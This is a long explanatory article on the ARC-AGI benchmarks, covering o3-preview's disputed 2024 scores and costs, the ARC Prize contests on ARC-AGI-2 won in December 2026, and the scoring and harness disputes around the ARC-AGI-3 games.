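Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of the AI industry, complained in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that an ordinary viewer of OpenAI's announcement would have thought the model took the test without training for it, with a few examples per puzzle, as a person would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had added to the confusion by suggesting that the company had not targeted the test. Marcus also quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped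 that a model close to AGI would not need training on the particular task.

OpenAI was allowed to train on those 400 puzzles, which Chollet had released for that purpose, and Marcus himself called the test legitimate under its rules. The ARChitects had trained on the same puzzles and on computer-generated variants. Mitchell saw no sign that OpenAI had used such variants, though she was not certain. o3-preview may well have had less training on ARC than the Kaggle entries.

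The comparison with other general-purpose models is more doubtful. GPT-4o and o1, which scored 5% and about 31%, had no such tuning as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, so an unknown part of the jump to 75.7% may come from training on the 300 puzzles. Ord raised this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). According to Marcus, Chollet agreed that the best experiment would have been to test the same model without the ARC training. The organisers still state in their report that they have not done this.

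It seems unlikely that training on 300 puzzles accounts for most of the jump in o3's score. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so the model could not have learned the answers from the training set, which is also easier than the test. It could have learned the format and the kinds of rule that Chollet likes to use, which might help a lot if it would otherwise misread the grids, but not much if it could already read them well.

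### The argument over brute force

Chollet had spent years arguing that larger language models would not solve his puzzles, but he treated o3-preview as an exception. In the organisers' report, he called the result a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new problems and said it did not come from brute force alone. He argued that no amount of computing would have got such scores out of GPT-4.

Chollet also offered an explanation, which he labelled speculation. In his view, an ordinary language model stores many small routines and retrieves one that fits the question, so it fails when a puzzle needs a routine it has never seen. A reasoning model can combine old routines into a new one by writing the steps in its chain of thought. He supposed that o3 searches through many possible chains, with a second model evaluating which look promising, much as a chess or Go program searches through possible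 moves.

Lambert thought the second model unnecessary because reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers, could teach one model to write good chains, and a vote over several chains would then select the answer. The token counts fit this simpler account. At 1,024 attempts, the totals imply chains of a length that a single model could plausibly write in one go, with no extra tokens to suggest a hidden search. The counts do not rule out a search inside each attempt.

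Mitchell at first wrote that solving the puzzles by brute-force computing "defeats the original purpose". The next day she withdrew the term "brute-force", because the model chooses its steps intelligently, and suggested "heuristic search" instead, but she kept her objection. She read Chollet's 2019 argument for efficiency as applying to computing as well as to practice. By that standard, she was also disappointed by the Kaggle winners, who used generated training puzzles and many candidate answers.

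Ord's criticism was that each further gain of a few points required multiplying the computing, which he wrote is typical of brute force, although some refined methods show the same pattern. He guessed that OpenAI's reasoning models did better than brute force, but the published data could not confirm or refute this, because nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. The smaller o3 run used over ten times as much computing per puzzle as o1's low setting, and the larger run used over a thousand times as much.

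In April 2025, after the organisers moved to the o1-pro price, o3-preview lay barely above the trend for o1 on the revised chart, and Ord thought that the ARC training could easily explain the remaining gap. This argument is now weaker because it relied on the tenfold price increase, and the later switch to $80 cut the estimated cost by a factor of 7.5, undoing most of the shift. His earlier point, that the two models had not been compared like for like, does not depend on the price.

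Repeated attempts can't explain o3-preview's score in the smaller run. It solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each, while Berman's program search, with up to 500 candidates per puzzle, had solved 53.6% of the same set a few weeks earlier. Voting among attempts also differs from trying everything until something works, because a vote succeeds only if the model produces the right grid more often than any other. The larger run, which used 1,024 attempts per puzzle to gain another 11.8 points, is much closer to what the critics had in mind. At the current price those points cost about $453,000, or $38,000 each, and without them the score would have stayed well short of 85%.

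A score that counts only finished grids does not show whether the model understands the rules behind its answers. In *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, Beger, Fu and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave o3 simpler puzzles, each built around a single concept, and asked it to state the rule as well as draw the grid. In one example, about top and bottom, o3 drew the correct grid, but its stated rule did not mention top or bottom and failed on two of the puzzle's own examples.

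### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within a week. On the semi-private set, it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and the organisers counted the other seven as wrong.

At the high setting, the model answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. The organisers kept this result off the leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first. If they had counted every missing answer as a failure, as they did at the medium setting, the score would have been about 30%.

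OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from o3-preview. It could also read images, had been trained further for chat and other products, and had less test-time compute. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, although its training data probably included some of the puzzles from the internet. Because so many things changed at once, the drop from 75.7% to 53% is weak evidence of how much the ARC training had helped o3-preview. Ord estimated that the released model kept about half of the preview's gain over o1, at a far lower cost.

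The 53% score was almost the same as the ARChitects' score on the private set, which they achieved with a much smaller model on an old processor. In April, customers could not buy a model that scored close to the 87.5% reported in December.

On the new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which have the same format but harder rules, the released o3 scored 1.9% at the low setting and 2.9% at medium. Chollet had warned in December that even the larger o3-preview run might score below 30% on the new set. The drop suggests that what o3 had learned about ARC-AGI-1 was fairly shallow. But other methods' scores also fell steeply, so the drop is not evidence that OpenAI in particular had trained for the test.

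### How far the cost has fallen

The price of a similar score on ARC-AGI-1 has since fallen rapidly. The middle four rows below come from the survey by Vahdati and colleagues, which covers results up to February 2026, and the last comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| System | Results from | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
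| o3-preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | By February 2026 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | By February 2026 | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | By February 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The best-known figure is a 390-fold fall in cost in one year, from about $4,500 for the larger o3-preview run to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Vahdati and colleagues attribute it largely to fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle, and less to more efficient reasoning. The o3-preview runs support this explanation, since going from 1,024 attempts to six cut the cost by a factor of 170 and lowered the score by 11.8 points. The six-attempt run cost only 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro.

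It also scored 14.8 points higher, though, and that part of the improvement is real. OpenAI could reduce o3-preview to six attempts but could not get 90% that way, so a model that reaches 90% with few attempts is doing something better. The exact multiple for the fall in price means little, because it is 290, 390 or 2,900 depending on which of the three prices one uses for o3-preview.

Comparing DeepSeek's model with the six-attempt run avoids most of the problems that parallel attempts cause. DeepSeek's model, 19 months later, scores 13 points higher than that run and costs about 1,300 times less per task. It also narrowly beats the larger run and costs over 200,000 times less per task.

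Few people expected costs to fall this quickly. In January 2025 Ord assumed that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year and hardware 1.4 times cheaper, which together cut costs roughly fourfold a year. At that rate a thousandfold fall takes five years. He guessed that AI systems would need somewhat less than six years to beat 88% at the price of a human solver, which he put at $3, but Claude Opus 4.6 did it in about one. Chollet, who reported paying people about $5 a puzzle, had come closer when he predicted that costs would fall dramatically within months and years.

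Some of the fall in cost per task may come from training on the public puzzles, since every company knows that buyers look at ARC scores. Vahdati and colleagues suspect that much of the progress on the leaderboard comes from huge amounts of synthetic data, which nobody outside the companies can check. The cost per task would not include spending on such training.

One hobby project's reported cost does include training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card, using the training puzzles and the worked examples from the test puzzles. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation set. The 67 cents covers all 400 puzzles, or less than a fifth of a cent each, but excludes his own time and the earlier versions.

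## ARC-AGI-2, 2025–2026: how the Grand Prize was won

The second ARC Prize opened on 26 March 2025 with a new set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and the same 85% target. The organisers kept the coloured grids, the worked examples and the two attempts, but made the rules harder to work out. Many rules involve several steps or depend on a key in the grid that gives each shape a meaning. The foundation reused the benchmark for the 2026 contest, and four teams finished above the target.

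### What the human baseline means

The organisers tested the puzzles on members of the public, with two to ten people attempting each one. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, at least two people solved each puzzle in the final selection. The human baseline is therefore 100%, but only for the panel as a whole, since a puzzle would qualify even if only two out of ten people solved it. One person taking the whole test would presumably score well below 100%, so the 85% target does not measure ordinary human performance on ARC-AGI-2, and it did not on ARC-AGI-1 either.

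ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles and 120 puzzles each in its public evaluation, semi-private and private sets. Uneven difficulty between sets had been a weakness of the first test, and the organisers tried to correct it. They seem to have come fairly close. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.1% on the public evaluation set and 72.9% on the semi-private one, although the public run cost only half as much per puzzle.

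### Twelve hours on four processors

In both years, entries had twelve hours on four L4 GPUs, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, to solve all 240 semi-private and private puzzles in a single run. That allowed an average of twelve minutes of GPU time per puzzle. The winning 2025 entry cost $0.20 per puzzle, or $48 for the run. The 2025 rules mentioned about $2.50 per puzzle, but the hardware limit was evidently much tighter.

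Some puzzles require more than one output grid, so an entry has to answer about 340 questions. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) calculated how many tokens a reasoning model with 27 billion weights could use on each question. On the contest machine, the model generates about 490 tokens a second, or 21 million in twelve hours, which leaves 62,000 per question. In its larger run, o3-preview used 57 million tokens on each puzzle, more than this model could generate in the entire contest.

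### NVARC's 24%

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. Two employees of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won it as NVARC, scoring 24.03% on the private set. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. Both had scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-1 a year earlier. The fourth- and fifth-place entries scored below 7%.

NVARC took over the ARChitects' published design from 2024 and put most of its new work into training data. To make synthetic ARC puzzles, programmers commonly write a generator that produces any number of new grids following an existing puzzle's rule. Another common method is to have a language model write new generators based on existing ones, which also produces new rules. NVIDIA describes a staged process that broke puzzles down into concepts and built new puzzles from those concepts. The team made about 103,000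 puzzles this way. With rotated and recoloured versions and several other collections of ARC-like puzzles, the training data came to 3.26 million samples.

The model has four billion weights and writes the answer grid directly, without a chain of thought. During the contest run, NVARC's software used test-time training with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a correction of the rank NVARC chose (256) needs 2 × 4,096 × 256 numbers, an eighth as many as the full matrix. The software then chose its answers by the ARChitects' method.

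None of the preparation counts towards the $0.20. The published sizes allow a rough estimate of the main training run's cost. Four pairs of grids with 361 cells each, the median input size in the public evaluation set, take about 2,900 tokens, so 3.26 million samples make 9.4 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 2.3 × 10²⁰ in total. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 160 hours, which costs some $300 at $2 an hour. Several passes through the data or a less efficient set-up could easily multiply that, but the language model's work in writing the puzzles, the failed training runs and the time of two specialists probably still cost far more.

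The ARChitects had meanwhile switched to a retrained diffusion model with eight billion weights. It fills in hidden cells in any order and can then revise its guesses, whereas a normal language model fills in a grid one cell at a time and cannot go back. They also changed how the model represents position, so that it treats the grid as two-dimensional instead of as one long line of text.

### More synthetic puzzles, and no gain

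Other entrants tried to improve on NVARC by adding puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh did so with unusual care, and their account gives some idea of what makes a good synthetic puzzle.

Each of their rules is a short program. In the simplest family, the program picks one object from the grid (the largest, for example), changes its shape and draws the result. The options combine to give 129,600 programs, but many of these do the same thing, so the software ran each candidate on a fixed set of test grids. It rejected any candidate whose outputs matched an earlier rule's, either directly or after a rotation or reflection. Of 89,600 candidates for the larger part of the rule collection, 37,102 passed.

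A puzzle based on a good rule is still flawed if its examples also fit another rule, because it then has two defensible answers. The software shortlisted the closest competing rules and accepted a puzzle only if each of them failed on at least two of the six pairs of grids. It also rejected any puzzle that one of twelve simple tricks could solve, such as copying an example's output. The final collection had 12,000 rules and 95,993 puzzles, and took 56 hours to build on 14 ordinary processors.

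When Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's model further on 1,920 real puzzles, its average semi-private score rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. Better scheduling across the four processors raised it to 33.06%. A version trained on the real puzzles and all 95,993 synthetic ones scored 28.61%, and no other mixture with synthetic puzzles scored higher than training on the real ones alone.

This is weak evidence against synthetic data in general, because NVARC's model had already trained on over three million samples and the new puzzles did not look much like the test puzzles. Their input grids were about twice as large, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. But it suggests that making more puzzles does not reliably raise scores, even when all of them are sound.

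Other entrants also put a lot of work into preparation for little return. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, from Trelis, describes about three months of work by two entrants on a program-writing system that scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, the equivalent of two puzzles out of 120. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), an entrant's paper despite its title, describes generating over 2.3 million puzzles to train a model of only 200 million weights.

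### Very small systems

The cap on computing also suited people who wanted to find out how small a solver could be. The 2025 first prize for papers went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights, about 570 times fewer than NVARC's model. It works with the puzzle, a current answer and a set of internal notes. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Because it reuses the same weights at every step, it can do a lot of computing without being large. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

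CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and starts from random values for every puzzle, with no earlier training. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle. Listing a 20-by-20 grid in ten colours cell by cell takes about 1,330 bits, but if the grid is a mirror image of another one, the instruction "mirror it" takes very few. A rule that shortens the description of all the examples is probably the right rule, and the network can apply it to the new input. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, 240 puzzles would take 80 hours, so it might not have fitted within the contest's 48 GPU-hours without changes.

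The paper prizes probably encouraged this work more than the cap did. Jolicoeur-Martineau received $50,000, twice what NVARC got for the top score. Under the *ARC Prize 2025* rules, accuracy was one of six equally weighted criteria for judging papers.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 system, as an evolutionary search for the programs that best compress a puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It uses no neural network. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set at $0.000035 a task, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. It needs less than five minutes for all 240 contest puzzles, so Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC's published system. The two systems together scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

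Case and Danger take this as evidence that symbolic and neural methods work better together than apart. They may be right, but the gain is only 2.6 points, comes from one combined score, and could partly be luck. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% when Nguyen and Trinh ran it, and they found that repeated runs of an identical NVARC system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

Models trained from scratch did better than these examples suggest. Vakde's hobby model reached 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, a 76-million-weight model, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above NVARC's winning score from the year before.

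### Refinement loops and their price

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A refinement loop takes a candidate solution, tests it, and uses the result to make a slightly better one. Berman's 2024 program search already worked like this. In 2025 he had the model write and improve instructions in plain English instead of Python, and Eric Pang built up a library of useful program parts from one puzzle to the next. The organisers also count test-time training, which improves the model's weights, and the long chains of thought in which commercial models check and correct themselves. The term is so broad that calling a system a refinement loop does little to explain why it succeeded.

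The clearest measurement comes from the company Poetiq. Its software prompts a commercial model to write code for a puzzle, runs the code, has the model fix the errors, and combines the results of several independent runs. On ARC-AGI-2, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to about $31, a factor of 38.

An observer objected that the method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real work. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but its system for building solvers was general. The ARC organisers partly agreed with the objection. They said the loops they had seen were tied to one domain, but they expected general versions to follow.

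All the scores below are for the semi-private set, without the contest's time limit. Most date from early February 2026, when 72.9% was the highest verified result. Qwen3.8-27B, which came out later that year, is free for anyone to download.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
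| Modality-driven search | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.4% | $0.45 |

At the start of the year, the best commercial result was three times NVARC's score and cost almost 200 times as much per task. In January the organisers judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85%, but that doing so efficiently still needed new science.

### The colour code

The organisers also suspected that commercial models were doing well partly because their training data included ARC material. The organisers' test software gives a model each grid as rows of digits and does not mention colours or the name of the benchmark. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included the lines "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC's colour scheme, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

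This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the most familiar alternative, computer terminal numbering, makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan. The model's training data evidently included enough ARC material for it to identify the format and reproduce the matching colours.

This does not show that the model had seen any of the hidden puzzles. It could have learned the colour scheme from public code, papers and discussions of ARC without practising any puzzles. A correct colour name also does not show that the knowledge raised the score. The organisers say they cannot measure the effect, or tell whether companies trained on ARC deliberately. One test would be to shuffle the digits or replace them with unfamiliar symbols. Every puzzle would stay logically the same, so a large drop in the score would show that familiarity with the format mattered.

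The organisers also worry more broadly about what they call knowledge-dependent overfitting, which can happen without a leak. The hidden puzzles come from the same designers as the public ones and resemble them closely, so a model trained on the public puzzles and many variations can do well on the hidden set without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. The same criticism applies to the Kaggle entries, whose builders openly trained them on ARC-like puzzles.

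### What better free models added

The run-time budget stayed the same from 2025 to 2026, so higher scores had to come from what entrants brought to the contest. The free models available to them had improved a lot.

Nguyen and Trinh document this most clearly. They could not get NVARC's specialised model above 34.86%, but they raised the general reasoning model Qwen3.8-27B from 26.81% to 44.03% on the same machine. They trained it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most of the gain came from managing the twelve hours better. Their software limited how long the model could reason and started a long first attempt at every question before any second attempt. After each answer, it also had the model write a program, which the software checked against the puzzle's examples. The final score was slightly higher than the ARC organisers had measured for the original model with no time limit.

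Their best score, 56.67%, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each of its layers contains 512 small sub-networks, called experts, and activates only a few at a time, so the model uses six billion of its 125 billion weights for any one token. The contest machine can run six billion weights quickly, but it has to keep all 125 billion loaded, which takes over 60 of the machine's 96 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per weight.

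Nguyen and Trinh removed the experts that seemed to matter least, leaving first 384 per layer and finally 296. They based the final cut partly on which experts the model used on ARC training puzzles. Together with other savings, this made room for 3.6 times as many tokens of working memory, so the model could work on more puzzles at once. The pruning was tailored to ARC, and the discarded experts may well matter for other tasks.

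Nguyen and Trinh report 189 trial runs on the semi-private puzzles, which would total 9,072 GPU-hours if each run took the full twelve hours. They learned a little more from each run about what worked on those same 120 puzzles, which is partly why the final ranking uses the private set.

### The results of 4 December 2026

Four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs, the company that MindsAI's team had joined, came second. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for Chen's score is about 86% to 96%. A system whose true accuracy was below 85% is therefore unlikely to have scored this high by luck, though one could plausibly have reached o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 that way.

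The winning solutions are open source and can run offline, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments show how an entrant could get from 24% to 57% with a better free model and careful use of the machine. Gaining the remaining 34 points to reach Chen's score is harder, because the puzzles left over are presumably the hardest. Chen's score beat the best commercial result from February by 18 points. If Chen's run used the full budget, it cost about $0.20 a task, compared with $38.99 for the commercial result.

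The organisers had changed what the "Grand Prize" was for during the year. In the March rules, ARC Prize said it would go to the top score because this was the last official contest on ARC-AGI-2. By June it was for the best written account, and a separate $150,000 bonus would go to the first entry to reach 85%. The four teams shared that bonus. The rules let the organisers adjust the number of awards, and they scored all the final entries after the deadline, so it would have been hard to say who was first.

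EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the Grand Prize. Chen received roughly $450,000 in total, including paper-track money. An equal share of the bonus for passing the 85% threshold would be $37,500, less than a tenth of that total. First place paid $75,000 and second place $50,000, so a team already above 85% had good reason to keep improving. In 2024, by contrast, $600,000 of the $1 million purse had depended on passing the threshold.

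### Participation

The number of teams hardly changed in the second year, when nobody came close to the target, and then rose almost sixfold.

| Year | Contests on Kaggle | Teams | Entries | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 708 |

The 2026 figures combine two contests, and a team that entered both may count twice. Even if every team had entered both, there would still have been over 4,200 teams, nearly three times as many as in 2025. Entries per team stayed between 10 and 12 throughout, so the growth in entries came from more teams taking part.

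The prize money doubled in 2026, and the new ARC-AGI-3 games attracted their own entrants. Better tools probably also made it easier to take part. Case and Danger, for example, used Claude models to help with their code and research. The number of papers grew even faster than the number of teams, rising almost eightfold in the first year that the organisers made papers a separate track.

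## ARC-AGI-3, 2026: counting actions and the dispute over test software

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of the first two tests with small turn-based video games. Players get no worked examples, instructions or stated goal, and must learn by playing how each game works and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize foundation released the games on 25 March 2026, together with a contest that ran alongside the last ARC-AGI-2 contest.

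### The games

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones taught.

In one game, cd82, one key rotates a container, another pours paint, and the player must reproduce a picture shown in the corner. The player has to notice what both keys do, guess that the picture is the goal, and realise that the container must face the right way before pouring. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified what both keys did by its sixth move but never combined the two facts.

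The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. They also checked that the games differed, treating two as too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims that humans score 100%, which therefore means, as it did for ARC-AGI-2, that at least one person could finish each game. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

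The foundation divided the games into three sets, and scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

| Set | Games | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration and self-reported scores |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation's tests of commercial models |
| Private | 55 | The contest on Kaggle |

### Scoring a level

The score measures how few actions a system needs compared with a person who is also playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls this relative human action efficiency and defines it for each completed level as

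level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. The baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level. If there is an even number of them, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values.

Suppose five testers finish a level in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60 actions, so the baseline is 30. A system that takes 40 actions scores (30 ÷ 40)², or 56%. At 60 actions it scores 25%, half what it would score without squaring. At 20 actions the formula gives 225%, which the cap reduces to 115%.

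Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. If the example is level 4 of six, its weight is 4 ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 19%, and a score of 56% on it adds 10.7 points to the game score. A game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that misses only the last of six levels gets at most 71%. The total score is the average over all games.

The ARC Prize Foundation relaxed the scoring within weeks of the launch. It had originally used the second-best tester's action count as the baseline and capped each level at 100%. Under that version, the baseline in the example would be 22, and a system that took 40 actions would score 30% instead of 56%.

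### What the count leaves free

Only moves that reach the game count as actions. Between moves, a system can reason for any length of time, run other software and discard any number of plans without lowering its score. In the terms of Chollet's 2019 paper, the formula limits experience but not computation.

Many entrants used this freedom to build agents that copy the game in Python. The agents guess the rules from the moves so far, write a program that follows them, and test plans in it before acting in the real game. One such system, Retrodict, requires a proposed rule to reproduce everything already recorded before the agent makes a real move based on it.

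The formula does make brute force inside the game useless. The foundation also stops any agent on its leaderboard that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level, or 150 in the example above, so the slowest possible finish scores 4%.

ARC Prize's testing policy still caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve runs the organization published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September cost more, with the cheapest at $17,332.

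### The contest and its milestone prizes

The contest kept the usual rules on internet access and publication. ARC Prize set aside $700,000 of the $850,000 in prize money for the first entry to score 100%. If nobody won that award, it would carry over to the next annual contest.

That target is much stricter than 85%. An entry that played 54 of the 55 private games perfectly and failed only the last level of the remaining one, a six-level game, would score 99.5% and get none of the $700,000. An entry can still get a perfect game score without matching the human baseline on every level, because a fast level can score up to 115% and make up for a slow one.

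Another $75,000 went to the best final scores, with $40,000 for first place. The remaining $75,000 was split between two rounds of milestone prizes, on 30 June and 30 September, for the leading entries whose code had been published by then. First place in each round won $25,000. In 2024 the teams had kept their methods secret until the contest ended, and the milestone prizes paid entrants to publish while rivals still had time to copy their methods.

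Tufa Labs won the first round with a system called The Duck. It turned the game state into Python variables, and Qwen 3.6 27B, a free model with 27 billion weights, wrote and ran code to choose each move. The second- and third-placed entries, Reki and forge, gave pictures of the board to another free model, Gemma-4-31B, which chose the next moves directly.

Elaborate preparation does not seem to have helped these teams much. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had made its model play worse, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images. Forge did best with its author's extra components switched off. Its author also found that scores on the public games were a poor guide to the contest leaderboard, as the designers intended when they made the hidden games different from the public ones.

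### The first scores

Commercial models did very poorly at first, scoring 0.26% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, according to the foundation. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, at a cost of about $10,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Karten's *Continual Harness* lists the best official score on 30 June as 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%.

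The foundation studied 160 of the spring runs to find out what was going wrong. Models often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, took one for Breakout and looked for a ball and a paddle. Models also drew wrong conclusions from success. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough for this to work, but the model then kept clicking uselessly on level 2. According to Kamradt, quoted in The Decoder, Opus had settled on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any.

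### OpenAI's two settings

On 29 July OpenAI offered another explanation for its low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the foundation's harness.

After each move, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model still had access to its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 full grids at one character per cell.

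OpenAI changed both in its own harness, which kept the reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, replacing old material with a summary when the history grew too long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The explanation fits some of the spring failures better than others. Losing its reasoning after every move might well be why GPT-5.5 kept cycling through theories, but that loss does not so easily explain why Opus 4.7 kept using a wrong theory for most of a game.

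OpenAI measured its new score of 38.3% on the public games, whereas the foundation's official scores come from the semi-private ones. Some readers still took the result as a win over Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially. If the two settings had raised both scores in proportion, the model's official score would have been about 22%, well below that of Opus 5. The foundation's technical paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores, but the current testing policy describes the public games as harder.

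Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer could use and that the company had not developed for the test. He conceded that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and the cost.

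### A perfect score on the public games

On 21 August NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had scored 100% on the 25 public games, completing all 183 levels. It used Claude Opus 5, which NVIDIA says scores about 30% on its own. The rest came from Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a harness that gives the model lasting memory, coding tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. Puget, one of the two members of the team that won the 2025 ARC contest, was one of the engineers behind it.

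NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up programs for its own processors. The agent explored over 500 ideas and beat a leading hand-tuned program by up to 10.5%. For ARC-AGI-3, the engineers kept the agent but replaced the tools and the method of evaluation. They concluded that how well an agent handles long tasks depends on the design of the whole system, not just the model.

Others had already reached similar scores for little money. The self-reported results that ARC Prize lists for the public games include 99.9% for $654 on 19 July and 100% for $2,986 on 29 July. In May, another group's system had scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000.

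These scores are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, because the builders could play all 25 public ones as often as they liked. The foundation demonstrated this problem at the launch by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. AVO's record on processor code is better evidence that it is a general system, but NVIDIA's announcement gives no result for the hidden games.

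### GPT-6 Astra

In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. The foundation published results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

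| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Higher effort settings, which make the model reason more, usually made the run cheaper, probably because the model then needed fewer actions. Each action requires a separate request, and the model has to reread the history of the game every time.

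If reading costs 10 cents per request, a model that adds 1 cent of reasoning per request and needs 100 actions costs $11.00 for the level, while one that adds 4 cents but needs only 40 actions costs $5.60. Failure is especially expensive because a stuck agent may keep making requests until the cut-off at five times the human baseline.

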